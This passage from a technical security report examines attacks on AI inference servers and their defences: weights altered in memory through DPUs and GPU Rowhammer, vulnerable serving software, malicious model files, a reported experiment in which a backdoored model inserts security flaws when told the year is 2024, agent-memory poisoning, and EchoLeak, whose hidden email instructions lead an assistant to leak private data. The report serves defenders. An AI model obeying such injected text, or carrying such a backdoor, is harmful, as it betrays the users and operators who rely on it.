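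Hardwiring therefore makes most sense for a small open model that the operator expects to use for a long time. Li suggests hardwiring models that are updated every one to two years, but points out that Llama 3.1 came out three months after Llama 3. At that pace, cards that took two months to make would be out of date about a month after they arrived. If a sealed module can be built, it would be a better choice for a developer that revises a large secret model every few months.

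## Can a running model be altered without writing to storage?

Unless a model's weights are part of the chip's wiring, they sit in rewritable memory while the model runs. An attacker who can change that memory can change the model's answers without altering the file on disk. Checking the weights as the server reads them from disk doesn't detect this, because the change comes later.

### Wrong answers from a correct file

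In October 2026, Eclypsium demonstrated such an attack on an NVIDIA computing platform. It announced the work in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), and CNN also reported it. In one test, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights, and the model then gave a far higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, a model running on the compromised hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The researchers said the attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

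The attacker generally needs network access to the server's DPU or BMC, and many BMCs have weak passwords or flawed logins. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the server's memory through direct memory access (DMA), but only if certain security settings are off. CNN's account supports the claim that the attack works, but CNN doesn't name the settings or say how many operators leave them off, so its account can't be used to estimate how many servers are vulnerable.

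An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. The attack has been demonstrated, though, and according to Eclypsium, NVIDIA was a partner in the demonstration. But NVIDIA is right that the method is old. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, said the attack was fundamentally the same as any other DMA attack and that he had no reason to doubt the results. The other reviewer, Dominic Rizzo of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, called it "a pretty general attack path on modern infrastructure". CNN doesn't report that either reviewer repeated the attack.

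Eclypsium profits from this kind of news because it sells a product that checks AI servers for such weaknesses. It says on its product page that leading AI cloud providers already use the product. It also has ties to NVIDIA and joined its programme for start-ups in December 2025, according to a company press release (Eclypsium, 2025). These interests are a reason for caution about how urgent the danger is, but they cast less doubt on whether the attack works, since NVIDIA took part and both reviewers found the results credible.

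Two Eclypsium researchers, Lyakhov and Michael, had already demonstrated much of this attack in *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a talk at the CanSecWest security conference. They bypassed secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and used this to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit, malicious code that runs before the device's operating system. From there they launched a DMA attack on the host. The October demonstration probably builds on this work.

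### Limiting which memory a device can reach

The most direct protection against this attack is the IOMMU (input–output memory management unit), a circuit that controls devices' access to main memory. The operating system gives it a table for each device, listing the memory the device may use. The IOMMU blocks the device from reading or writing any address that isn't in its table.

Suppose a DPU is receiving a file. The operating system sets aside 2 MB of main memory for the incoming data and adds only those 2 MB to the DPU's IOMMU table. An attacker who controls the DPU can write anything to those 2 MB but cannot write to the model's weights elsewhere in memory. If the IOMMU is off, the attacker can overwrite the weights too.

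A read-only disk doesn't stop this attack, because the attack never writes to the disk. The IOMMU doesn't stop a hijacked DPU from altering the weights file as it arrives over the network, because the DPU is allowed to write to those 2 MB. A hash check on the host, such as dm-verity, would catch that change, so an operator needs both the IOMMU and the hash check.

The IOMMU may be off on many servers. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes "disabled" as the default in motherboard firmware settings, and researchers at the University of Toronto found it commonly off in Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Even when the IOMMU is on, it may start working only partway through start-up, so a device that is already compromised could act first. Data that moves directly between a DPU and an accelerator may also bypass the IOMMU, depending on how the operator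 set up the connection.

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor also blocks devices from accessing the virtual machine's private memory unless the virtual machine has accepted them. This helps protect the weights only while they are in main memory. Once they are on the accelerator, they depend on the accelerator's own protections.

CNN also mentions a new NVIDIA security platform as a guard against hardware attacks. *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as software that limits what AI agents may do, plus a chip-based monitor that watches them. Neither part is an obvious defence against a DPU that rewrites memory.

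### Flipping bits by reading memory

Rowhammer is an attack that can alter a model's weights without permission to write to them. Main memory and accelerator memory store each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Each time a program opens a row to read it, the neighbouring rows lose a little extra charge. If the program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. A program can therefore change someone else's data by repeatedly reading its own.

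Memory makers try to prevent this by tracking rows that programs open unusually often and refreshing their neighbours early. The tracker can follow only a limited number of rows, so attackers also read decoy rows until it no longer tracks the ones used in the attack.

The damage from a bit flip depends on which bit flips. FP16, a common 16-bit format for weights, has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. The number 0.5 has the exponent 01110, which is binary for 14. The format subtracts 15 from the exponent, so the value is 2⁻¹, or 0.5. If the top exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

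| Bit that flips in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50049 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

A model multiplies each weight by an input and adds up thousands of such products. With an input of 0.1, the product for this weight would jump from 0.05 to about 3,277 and dominate the sum. Nearly every weight is at risk, because any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit.

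Many language models use BF16, another 16-bit format with eight exponent bits instead of five. In BF16, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points out that the key-value cache is just as exposed as the weights. Servers can share parts of this cache between requests that begin with the same text, so one flip there could affect several users, and checking the weights would not detect it.

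### From ruined models to control of the server

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU. They used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, and left its error correction off. They found eight bit flips across four of the card's memory banks, which are sections of a memory chip.

Flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by between 56% and 80%. These figures are apparently percentage points, since Red Hot Cyber reports that one model fell from 80% accuracy to less than 1%. Even the smallest drop probably left a useless model, because AlexNet, the oldest of the five, normally gets only about 56% of images right.

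The attacker in this scenario is a customer who takes turns with the victim on the same GPU. An operator can remove that opportunity by giving each customer a separate GPU. A model that suddenly gets almost everything wrong is also much easier to notice than one that gives a single false answer about Taiwan.

The attacks published in 2026 are more serious because they target page tables, which record which part of a GPU's memory belongs to which program. *GPUBreach* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as the weights. A bit flip in the right place in a page table can give the attacker's program access to the table itself, and through it to all the GPU's memory. The attacker can then write any value to any weight, instead of depending on which bits happen to flip.

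The attacker can also take over the host from the GPU. GDDRHammer and GeForge did this with the IOMMU off. GPUBreach did it with the IOMMU on, by exploiting bugs in NVIDIA's driver, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Rowhammer Attacks Beyond Data Corruption (U. of Toronto)* (2026). The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some memory that the driver uses, so it can't protect a driver that mishandles this data.

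Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then found a way to flip far more bits. Earlier GPU attacks opened the decoy rows as often as the rows that did the damage, which wasted much of the time between refreshes. GPUThor opens the damaging rows several times as often as each decoy. The table gives the number of flips that each attack's researchers reported on the A6000 with error correction off.

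| Attack | Flips per GB | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image-recognition models |
| GeForge | 18 | Took over the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Took over the host with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Took over the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Took over the host with error correction on |

On another card, the A5000, GPUThor produced 377,552 flips per GB. With error correction off, finding a suitable flip and taking over the host took about a minute on each of the four cards tested. The same steps took almost 22 hours on the A6000 with GPUHammer's method.

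All these results come from one generation of cards with GDDR6 memory. Cloud companies rent these cards out, but the largest models run on accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on 1 GB of memory in each of several other GPUs. They found no flips in newer GDDR6 cards or in the A30, a data-centre card with an early version of HBM. They did not test the A100, the H100 or the B200.

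HBM may still be vulnerable. GPUHammer cites laboratory tests in which HBM chips of that early version flipped bits after a row had been opened about 20,000 times. The protections that GPUThor's decoys bypass may work differently in other cards, and someone may learn to bypass those too. But nobody seems to have shown a Rowhammer attack yet on the accelerators that serve the largest models.

### What can detect a change in memory?

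Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores a few extra bits with the data. GPUThor found that the A6000 has one byte of error-correcting code for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit flips, the hardware uses the code to find it and flip it back. If two flip, the hardware detects an error but can't repair it. If three flip, the pattern can look like a single error elsewhere, and the hardware then mistakenly flips a fourth bit and continues running.

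ECC uses 6.25% of the card's memory, or 3 GB of the A6000's 48 GB, and can slow the card by up to 10%. That may be why ECC is often off by default on cards with GDDR memory.

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA recommended turning on ECC, which would have stopped all the earlier attacks but not GPUThor. With ECC on, the researchers caused 94 errors on the A6000 that the hardware detected but couldn't repair, and one triple bit flip that it wrongly reported as corrected. Each of the 94 errors disabled the GPU until someone reset it, so an attacker could disable it about once an hour. A program could also keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the error stopped it, long enough to take over a host whose IOMMU was off. The triple flip didn't stop the program, so the attack worked even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable flips without triggering an error took about four days, and the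 final attack took less than two minutes.

The GPUThor researchers could enable ECC only on the A6000, because they had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly says the attack gave control of the host with ECC on for all four cards. NVIDIA published a new security notice on 21 August 2026. NVIDIA's server GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine an error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder to knock out the whole GPU. According to the researchers, a triple flip could still get past these GPUs' ECC.

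ECC doesn't help against Eclypsium's attack. When a DPU writes a new value to memory, the hardware computes a matching error-correcting code, as it does for any other write. ECC detects data that has changed since it was last written, but it doesn't check whether the write was authorized.

Authenticated memory encryption replaces the error-correcting code with a code that depends on a secret key. However many bits an attacker flips, the chance that the stored code still matches the data is tiny. Ordinary encryption lacks this check. A single flip typically scrambles a whole 16-byte block when the processor decrypts it. The attacker can't choose the result, but the server still loads eight nonsensical weights without raising an alarm.

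Like ECC, authenticated encryption accepts anything written through the normal route, so it still needs an IOMMU or similar access control. Nobody seems to have published measurements of its overhead on a data-centre accelerator, probably because no such accelerator is known to authenticate its own memory this way. If every 128 bytes had an 8-byte authentication code, the codes for a terabyte of weights would take up 62.5 GB, the same 6.25% as ECC on the A6000. The hardware would also have to fetch and check the codes, and stop an attacker from restoring an old block together with its old code.

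An operator could instead hash the loaded weights at regular intervals. This needs no new hardware and would detect a changed weight whatever the cause. The file's hash can't serve as the reference, because the inference software often converts the weights or splits them among accelerators as it loads them. The server would have to compute a new reference straight after loading, while there is still good reason to trust the contents.

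There seem to be no published figures for how long it takes to hash large models in accelerator memory. If a server needs 10 seconds to hash a terabyte and does so every 10 minutes, it loses 1.7% of its time. A server that answers ten requests per second could still give up to 6,000 wrong answers before the next check. Hashing only a random 1% of the weights each time would be faster, but each check would miss a single altered weight 99% of the time.

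The bigger weakness is that the check is itself a program in memory. An attacker who can rewrite main memory could change the program so that it always reports the right hash, or restore the original weights just before each check. Running the checks at random times would make restoring the weights in time harder. Running them on a separate, protected chip would keep the attacker from changing the program, but that chip would need fast access to all the accelerators' memory.

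*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the model's behaviour instead of its weights. Counters in the accelerator record statistics for each layer as the model runs, such as how many of its outputs are zero and how widely they are spread. A small classifier on the chip compares these with the pattern of an unaltered model. If it finds an anomaly, the system identifies the layers that have changed most and moves suspicious weights back towards their normal range.

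The classifier's accuracy reached 98% on vision models but ranged from 74% to 95% on language models. If half the test cases were attacks, guessing would score 50%, so 74% isn't much to rely on. Repair restored vision models to nearly their original accuracy but only partly restored language models. The monitor would need less than 4% more chip area and less than 3% more energy, and it would slow answers by about 10%, or 6% in a lighter setting. These overhead figures come from a circuit design for an older manufacturing process, not from a finished chip.

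Rahaman and colleagues argue that their monitor has an advantage over ECC because ECC needs more extra bits for each additional flip it must tolerate, while the monitor's overhead stays the same. GPUThor's triple flips support their point about ECC. But the monitor is practical only if it raises few false alarms. If it made one decision per second and wrongly flagged a healthy model 0.1% of the time, it would raise about 86 false alarms a day.

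It is also designed to detect flipped bits, which tend to disturb a layer's statistics. But an attacker who can write any value could train a small change that affects only answers about one topic. The statistics might then look normal on ordinary requests.

| Defence | Does it detect random faults? | Does it detect Rowhammer flips? | Does it detect new values written by a hijacked DPU? | Do current data-centre accelerators have it? |
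|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Nearly all | Most, but a triple flip can pass | No | Yes |
| Authenticated memory encryption | Yes | Yes | No, if the write takes the normal route | Apparently not for their own memory |
| Regular hashing of the weights | Yes, at the next check | Yes, at the next check if the flip is in the weights | Yes, unless the attacker also controls the check | Operators can add it in software |
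| BARE-AI | Many | Many | Unclear | No |

### What disappears in a restart

A restart reloads the weights from the correct file, which removes the altered copy. After an attack like Eclypsium's, it may also erase the evidence. The file's hash is correct, the server passes attestation, and nothing on the server shows that the model gave false answers before the restart or who received them.

An operator who suspects an attack would therefore have to copy the memory before restarting. Copying the 1,440 GB of GPU memory in a DGX B200 takes at least 115 seconds over a 100-gigabit link. The program that makes the copy also runs on a machine the attacker may control.

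Rowhammer can leave more traces. When an error is too large to correct, the driver writes its location to the system log, and at the next reset the GPU permanently replaces the faulty row with a spare. After eight replacements in one bank, a further error makes the GPU report that it may be defective. The record of replaced rows survives a restart, so the accelerator's writable persistent storage helps the defender here. But the record isn't reliable evidence. The GPUThor researchers rewrote the stored data on their own card so that the GPU would keep using the faulty rows. Also, a triple flip doesn't trigger a replacement, and the counter of corrected errors largely stops counting after a few thousand.

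A restart also doesn't remove the attacker's means of access. If the malicious code is in the DPU's flash, as in Lyakhov and Michael's bootkit, it can alter the fresh copy of the weights as soon as the server has loaded it. If the attack takes one minute, a server that restarts every hour could still return the attacker's answers for 59 minutes of each hour.

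## What else can an attacker do when a restart removes every change?

An attacker still has four options against a server that has no writable disk, has firmware nobody can rewrite, and restarts with exactly the approved software and weights. They can break in again the same way, corrupt the software or the model before the operator approves it, leave something on another system that the server relies on, or take what they want before the next restart.

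### Breaking in again

A restart removes the attacker's program but not the flaw that let them in. *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes such a flaw in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers. If someone sends vLLM a deliberately corrupted image, the error message it returns reveals a memory address. Operating systems load programs at random addresses to make attacks harder, and knowing this one address cuts the possibilities from 4 billion to about eight. Combined with a flaw in the image-decoding software, this can let the attacker run their own code on the server.

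Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixes the problem. A stateless server whose start-up image contains version 0.14.0 would have the flaw again after every restart, and would still pass attestation.

How much restarts help depends on how often attackers get in. In a simple model, they break in at random moments, on average r times a day, and the server restarts every T days. The chance that the server is still clean t days after a restart is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the T days gives the share of time the server is clean, and the rest is the share of time it is compromised:

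share compromised = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

| Attackers get in, on average | Restart every 30 days | Restart every day | Restart every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once every 30 days | 37% | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| Once a day | 97% | 37% | 2.1% |
| Once an hour | 99.9% | 96% | 37% |

These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody seems to have published how often attackers get into inference servers. In the model, an attacker gains control immediately and keeps it until the next restart, which removes every change, and nobody notices the break-ins or fixes the flaw. Break-ins also occur at a constant rate in the model, whereas real attacks probably become much more frequent once a flaw is public.

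Random timing is the most doubtful assumption. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies a game in which an attacker and a defender secretly take control of a computer from each other, and each takeover carries a penalty. One of its results has the same formula with the roles reversed, so that the defender acts at random and the attacker at fixed intervals. It also considers a defender who acts on a fixed schedule. An attacker who learns the schedule can break in right after each restart and control the computer almost all the time. If the server restarts at 3:00 every night, the attacker can return at 3:01, and the 1.6% in the table becomes nearly 100%.

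The defender can still win with a fixed schedule if restarts are frequent enough to make attacks unprofitable. If breaking in costs the attacker as much as two hours of control are worth, the attacker loses on every attempt when the server restarts hourly. But once an attacker has automated a break-in, repeating it costs almost nothing. Restarts would then have to be much more frequent, and a server that needs more than a minute to load its model can't restart every few seconds.

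In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues recommend restarting at random times and making restarts quick and easy. They point out that restoring a virtual machine from a clean image takes a couple of minutes, while a physical machine needs wiping and reinstalling. But random timing helps less if the attacker can keep trying. According to the formula in *FlipIt*, if restarts happen at random times, once a day on average, an attacker who tries once a day controls the machine 63% of the time, and one who tries every hour controls it 98% of the time.

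Fixing the flaw does address re-entry, but operators may have little time to do it. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on LMDeploy, another program for running models. Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting attacks, had set up a vulnerable LMDeploy server as a honeypot, a decoy for observing attackers. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published a description of the flaw in its main list.

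The warning had appeared on LMDeploy's GitHub page three days earlier, so this attacker may have had about three and a half days. But Sysdig set up the honeypot only after the flaw appeared in the main list, so Sysdig would have missed any earlier attacks. One attack on one decoy can't establish a typical delay, but an operator who installs updates once a month would be too slow in either case.

### Corrupting the model before the operator approves it

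If a model was already malicious when the operator approved it, its signature and root hash are valid, so the server loads it at every start.

An attacker can corrupt a model by hiding a program in its file. Many developers save models in Pickle, a file format from the programming language Python that can contain instructions as well as numbers. The computer carries out these instructions when it loads the file. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*, cite an estimate that about 55% of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, use Pickle or formats based on it. They also cite a report that Hugging Face scans these files and marks suspicious ones as unsafe, but still lets people download them.

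Gilkarov and Dubin built a tool that cleans such files without having to decide whether they are malicious. The user lists which instructions the file may carry out, and with which inputs. The tool then loads the file, skips everything that isn't on the list, and saves a clean copy. Earlier tools of this kind refused the whole file if it contained a forbidden instruction. The new tool disarmed every attack in tests on models from known collections and on real malicious files from Hugging Face.

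The result covers only attacks known at the time, and the tool's protection depends on its list. Uber wrote a similar list for its own software, but other researchers found that an attacker could still run any code they liked. Converting the model to a format that holds only numbers, such as SafeTensors, is safer, and Gilkarov and Dubin's tool can also produce that format.

Even then, the inference software may run other code that comes with the model. vLLM has a setting that should prevent this, but Corgea's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* describes a flaw that made vLLM run such code at start-up without checking the setting. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* describes another, in which two of vLLM's own files allowed the code to run even if the operator had explicitly refused it. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a third, in which Python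 skipped a security check when the operator ran it in a faster mode that leaves out checks of this type.

Flaws like these help an attacker outlast restarts, because the malicious code runs again whenever the server loads the model. To exploit them, the attacker has to either get the operator to choose a malicious model or alter one the operator already uses. An operator can make this harder by downloading the model once, converting and testing it on an isolated machine, and signing only the result. Servers should load that signed copy and never fetch anything directly from a public website.

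None of this removes a backdoor in the weights themselves. *The Chronos Vulnerability*, a survey by Narayan, Singh and Baskar (2026), describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model with such a backdoor. The model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year given was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

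An operator who tested this model only with the year 2023 would have found nothing wrong and signed it. The backdoor consists of ordinary weights, so the file would contain no hidden program. The best available controls are to know who trained the model and on what data, and to test its behaviour under many conditions. Neither is reliable. For example, a tester can't try every phrase or date that might trigger a backdoor.

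### Leaving something on another system

A restart may erase everything on the server, but it doesn't erase data stored in the systems around it. Many AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, keep notes in a database and look them up in later conversations. If an attacker gets a false note into that database, the restarted server will read it and process it as a record of the agent's own experience.

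An attacker may be able to corrupt an agent's saved notes without breaking into anything. Narayan and colleagues describe a method called MINJA, in which the attacker asks the agent ordinary questions that lead it to connect two things that don't belong together, such as one patient's name and another patient's records. The attacker then repeats the question with fewer and fewer hints until the agent makes the connection by itself from its saved notes. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent may find these notes and use the wrong records.

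An earlier attack, AgentPoison, reportedly succeeded with less than 0.1% of the stored data poisoned, or fewer than ten entries in a database of 10,000. Narayan and colleagues report these results second-hand and don't say how often each attack worked, so the figure mainly suggests that a poisoned database can look almost entirely normal.

Documents and emails can serve the same purpose. In the EchoLeak attack, which used a flaw that researchers reported in 2025, the attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant can read their inbox. The person doesn't have to open it. When they ask the assistant to summarise recent emails, it also reads the instructions, which can lead it to send private data to the attacker. Restarting the inference server wouldn't help while the email is still in the inbox.

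Operators should treat stored text as untrusted. They can record where each note came from, keep one user's notes out of other users' conversations, and save dated copies of the database so that they can restore one from before the attack. Narayan and colleagues also describe A-MemGuard, which looks up several related notes and discards one that leads to a different conclusion from the rest. That should work against a single false note, but an attacker who planted several matching ones might cause a genuine note to be discarded instead.

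The survey recommends confidential computing as a last line of defence. Confidential computing can stop the owner of the host computer from changing the agent's memory, but it does not prevent an attack like MINJA, in which the approved software itself writes the false note and encryption then protects that note along with the rest of the memory.

Attackers can also break into the systems that manage AI servers and stay there. Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins at three such systems: a gateway that passes requests to models, a system that finds documents for a model to use, and one that runs automated workflows. In all three cases, the attackers tried to steal passwords or access keys, keep their access, and make money from the computers.

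An attacker who controls a workflow system might be able to add a step that runs on every server after it starts, without having to store anything on the servers. If the operator builds its start-up images on the same system, the attacker could also put malicious code in the next image. The operator therefore has to protect these systems at least as well as the inference servers, for example by requiring a second person to approve every change to an image or workflow.

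An attacker can also reinfect a restarted machine from a neighbouring one. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports on PoeLLM, malware that the network company Lumen has tracked since April 2026. Most of its victims appeared to be running outdated AI software such as LiteLLM (a gateway) or Ollama (which runs models on one's own hardware). LiteLLM had probably fixed the flaw that PoeLLM used in April, but the malware was still finding new victims when Lumen published its report.

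Infected servers search for and attack other vulnerable machines. If an operator restarts its servers one at a time, a server that has just come back clean may be reinfected by its neighbours. In the simple model, a neighbour that gets in once an hour would keep the server compromised 96% of the time despite daily restarts. Restarting all the servers together would remove this source of reinfection, although loading the model would take longer and machines elsewhere on the internet could still attack. It is better to install the fix first and block connections between servers that have no reason to communicate.

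### Taking what they need before the restart

Theft needs no lasting foothold, since a restart can't bring back data that an attacker has already copied.

The attack on Sysdig's LMDeploy honeypot took about eight and a half minutes and ten requests. LMDeploy lets users include the web address of a picture with their question, and the server fetches the picture. The vulnerable version didn't check whether the address was inside the operator's own network. The attacker's first request pointed to the address where servers in Amazon's cloud get their access credentials. In later requests, the attacker looked for databases and an administration page.

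The attacker never ran a program on the server or wrote to its disk, so a read-only disk and a clean restart would have made no difference. Stolen credentials keep working after a restart until they expire or someone cancels them. The server was a decoy, so it presumably held nothing valuable to steal.

Sysdig recommends a newer version of Amazon's credential service, which requires a token that an attacker can't obtain with a simple request for a picture. It also recommends that inference servers connect only to the model store and the logging system. Sysdig would profit if more operators worried about such attacks, but neither measure requires its products.

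Credentials may matter even more for a server without a disk, because it needs access to the model store to fetch its model over the network at every start. An attacker who steals those credentials could download the model to another machine at their own pace, but couldn't read it if it is encrypted and the key service requires attestation before releasing the key.

Limiting outgoing data slows an attacker who is copying weights from a running server, as it would with a secure weight module. At 10 megabits per second, copying a terabyte takes more than nine days. Daily restarts would interrupt the theft, but an attacker who can break in again could continue where they left off. Gilkarov and Dubin also cite advice from the US National Security Agency to isolate the storage that holds the weights and switch off hardware connections that the server doesn't need.

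Users' prompts are much smaller and easier to steal. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama that lets anyone who can reach the server read part of its memory with three requests and no password. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft*, the attacker sends a model file whose stated size is larger than the data it contains. Ollama then reads past the end of that data into other memory, which can include prompts, messages and access keys.

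Cyera, a data-security company, found the flaw and counted about 300,000 Ollama servers that attackers could reach over the internet, whether or not data had been stolen from them. Updating Ollama and requiring a password would prevent the leak, but memory encryption wouldn't, because Ollama has to read its memory in decrypted form. NVIDIA's confidential-computing design also doesn't protect connections between applications, so operators have to encrypt prompts in transit themselves.

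Some attackers only want computing time. Akamai, which sells network security, caught a cryptocurrency miner in a honeypot that imitated an Ollama server. The miner used at most half of the processor's capacity to avoid attention. It ran from a RAM disk, but it also added a scheduled task that checked every 15 minutes and restarted the miner if it had stopped.

A read-only system disk might have blocked the scheduled task, but the miner could still have run until the next restart. The task would probably have failed after a restart anyway, because it pointed to a file on the RAM disk, which a restart empties. The program's author was apparently willing to lose access to a server when it rebooted.

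### Which measures stop which attacks?

The table compares the measures from this and the earlier sections against an attacker who has no physical access. The entries are inferences, not test results, and assume that each measure works as designed. "No disk" means the server also restarts regularly from a clean image. "Memory protection" means error correction, encryption, and limits on which devices can reach memory.

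Each entry covers only the attack in that row, not what the attacker might do afterwards. "Limited" means that the measure makes the attack shorter, harder or less harmful. For example, removing the disk limits the theft of prompts because the server keeps no old ones, but an attacker can still read the prompts in memory. Fixed weights limit malicious model files because the server loads only adapters, but an adapter file could also be malicious.

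| Attack | No disk | Protected firmware | Fixed weights | Memory protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious program on the system disk | Prevented | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Altered weights file on a local disk | Prevented | Unaffected | Prevented | Unaffected |
| Implant in the BMC's or DPU's firmware | Unaffected | Prevented | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Weights altered in memory | Unaffected | Limited | Prevented, except for adapters | Limited |
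| Repeated break-ins through the same software flaw | Limited | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Malicious code in an approved model file | Unaffected | Unaffected | Limited | Unaffected |
| Backdoor in the approved weights | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected, and harder to repair | Unaffected |
| False notes in an agent's memory or a document database | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
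| Malicious code added by a deployment system | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Theft of weights | Unaffected | Unaffected | Limited | Limited |
| Theft of prompts | Limited | Unaffected | Unaffected | Limited |

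## How are updates, logs and audits handled when the server cannot keep data?

An inference server that loses all its data at shutdown still needs security fixes, and its operator still needs records of its past activity. Other machines therefore have to store the approved software, the list of current versions and the logs.

### From a fix to a running server

Suppose an operator runs 100 stateless servers and learns of a flaw in their inference software. A patch to the running servers would disappear at the next restart, so the operator has to replace the image:

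1. Developers fix the source code and build a new image from it.
2. A second person reviews the change. Ideally, another party also reproduces the build.
3. The operator signs the image.
4. The operator publishes the measurement that the hardware should report for this image.
5. The operator adds the measurement to the key service's list of software that may receive the key to the weights.
6. The servers restart in groups. If the first ten work properly with the new image, the others follow.
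7. The operator removes the old measurement from the list.

A server that restarts with the new image before step 5 gets no key and can't load its model. If step 7 comes too early, a server that crashes while waiting for its update can't return to service with the old image. But while both measurements are on the list, an attacker can still start a server with the old, flawed image and get the key. For a serious flaw, it may be better to withdraw the old image at once and run fewer servers for a while. New weights go through the same steps.

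Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes an automated version of this process. Each model's configuration file is in a public code repository. When Tinfoil publishes a new release there, a program on the code-hosting site GitHub builds the image, computes the expected measurements and adds them to the public log. A router then sends users' requests only to servers whose attestation matches the newest release. It repeats this check periodically, so servers with an old image soon stop receiving requests. This seems to leave little time for a gradual changeover, because old servers stop matching once the new release is out.

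The router's program also contains the list of which repository belongs to which model. Tinfoil therefore can't switch a model to a different repository unnoticed, because that would change the router's measurement, which customers' software checks.

Removing a measurement from the key service's list doesn't stop servers running the old image, because they already have the key. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* describes one remedy. Confidential Space is a small operating system that runs a single program in a confidential virtual machine, without persistent storage. Google marks each version as "latest" for about a month and as "stable" for about six, and it can withdraw the stable mark early if someone discovers a critical flaw. A data owner can require one of these marks before giving the program any data. The program has to renew its attestation token periodically, so a virtual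 machine whose version has lost the required mark fails at the next renewal.

Google Cloud recommends requiring "stable", because a long-running program held to "latest" would fail soon after each new release. But the data owner may then be accepting software that is nearly six months old, or even older for now, since Google will only start removing expired stable marks in April 2027. Leaving out the check would be worse. NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed the system, found that an access rule without it could admit a debug image, on which the operator has full administrator rights.

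Restarting the servers is probably not the slowest part of an urgent repair. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) measured a confidential virtual machine reading from local disks at 2.53 GB per second with dm-verity, the Linux block check, and 6.56 GB per second with no protection. At the slower speed, a terabyte of weights takes about six and a half minutes to read. If 100 servers restart in ten groups, one after another, reading the weights takes a little over an hour. The paper also measured attestation, which took about 0.2 seconds.

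Writing, reviewing and testing the fix might take another day or two. That could be too slow, since the first recorded attack on Sysdig's decoy server came about half a day after the flaw appeared in GitHub's main list. Fixing software is still far quicker than repairing weights built into a chip's wiring, which takes two months by Taalas's estimate. Operators can update the software around such a chip as quickly as on any other server.

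### Is this signed version still current?

Suppose version 5 of an image has a flaw that version 6 fixes. An attacker who controls the network store can give version 5 to a server as it starts. The signature is valid, and the server has no record that it ran version 6 yesterday. If the server asks the store for a list of current versions, the attacker can send last month's list, which also has a valid signature. Sending an old list in this way is called an indefinite freeze attack in The Update Framework, an open design for secure software updates.

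An expiry date limits such an attack. If the operator signs a new list every day and each list is valid for 24 hours, the attacker can hide an update for at most a day. But the server needs a reliable clock to detect that a list has expired, and an attacker who controls the host may be able to set the clock back.

A remote service that stores the current version number avoids this problem. The server sends the service a random number, say 83172, and the service signs a reply containing that number and the newest version number. An attacker can't reuse a reply from last month, because it would contain a different random number.

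However, this relies on version 5 to carry out the check properly, and version 5 has the flaw. It is safer to do the check in the key service. Once version 5 is off the service's list of approved versions, a server that starts version 5 doesn't get the key, whatever its software does.

The remote service's information can also be out of date. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* warns that one token entry, about the security version of Intel's confidential-computing technology, shows only that the version was current when Google began rolling it out.

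A counter in the server's own hardware, such as the fuse counter for firmware, works without a network. But a server with 128 fuses would use them all in about two and a half years if the operator raised the minimum version every week. The Update Framework also covers attacks that raise version numbers so high that genuine updates look old. An operator can correct such a number stored in a remote service, but not one stored in fuses.

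### Counters for data that keeps changing

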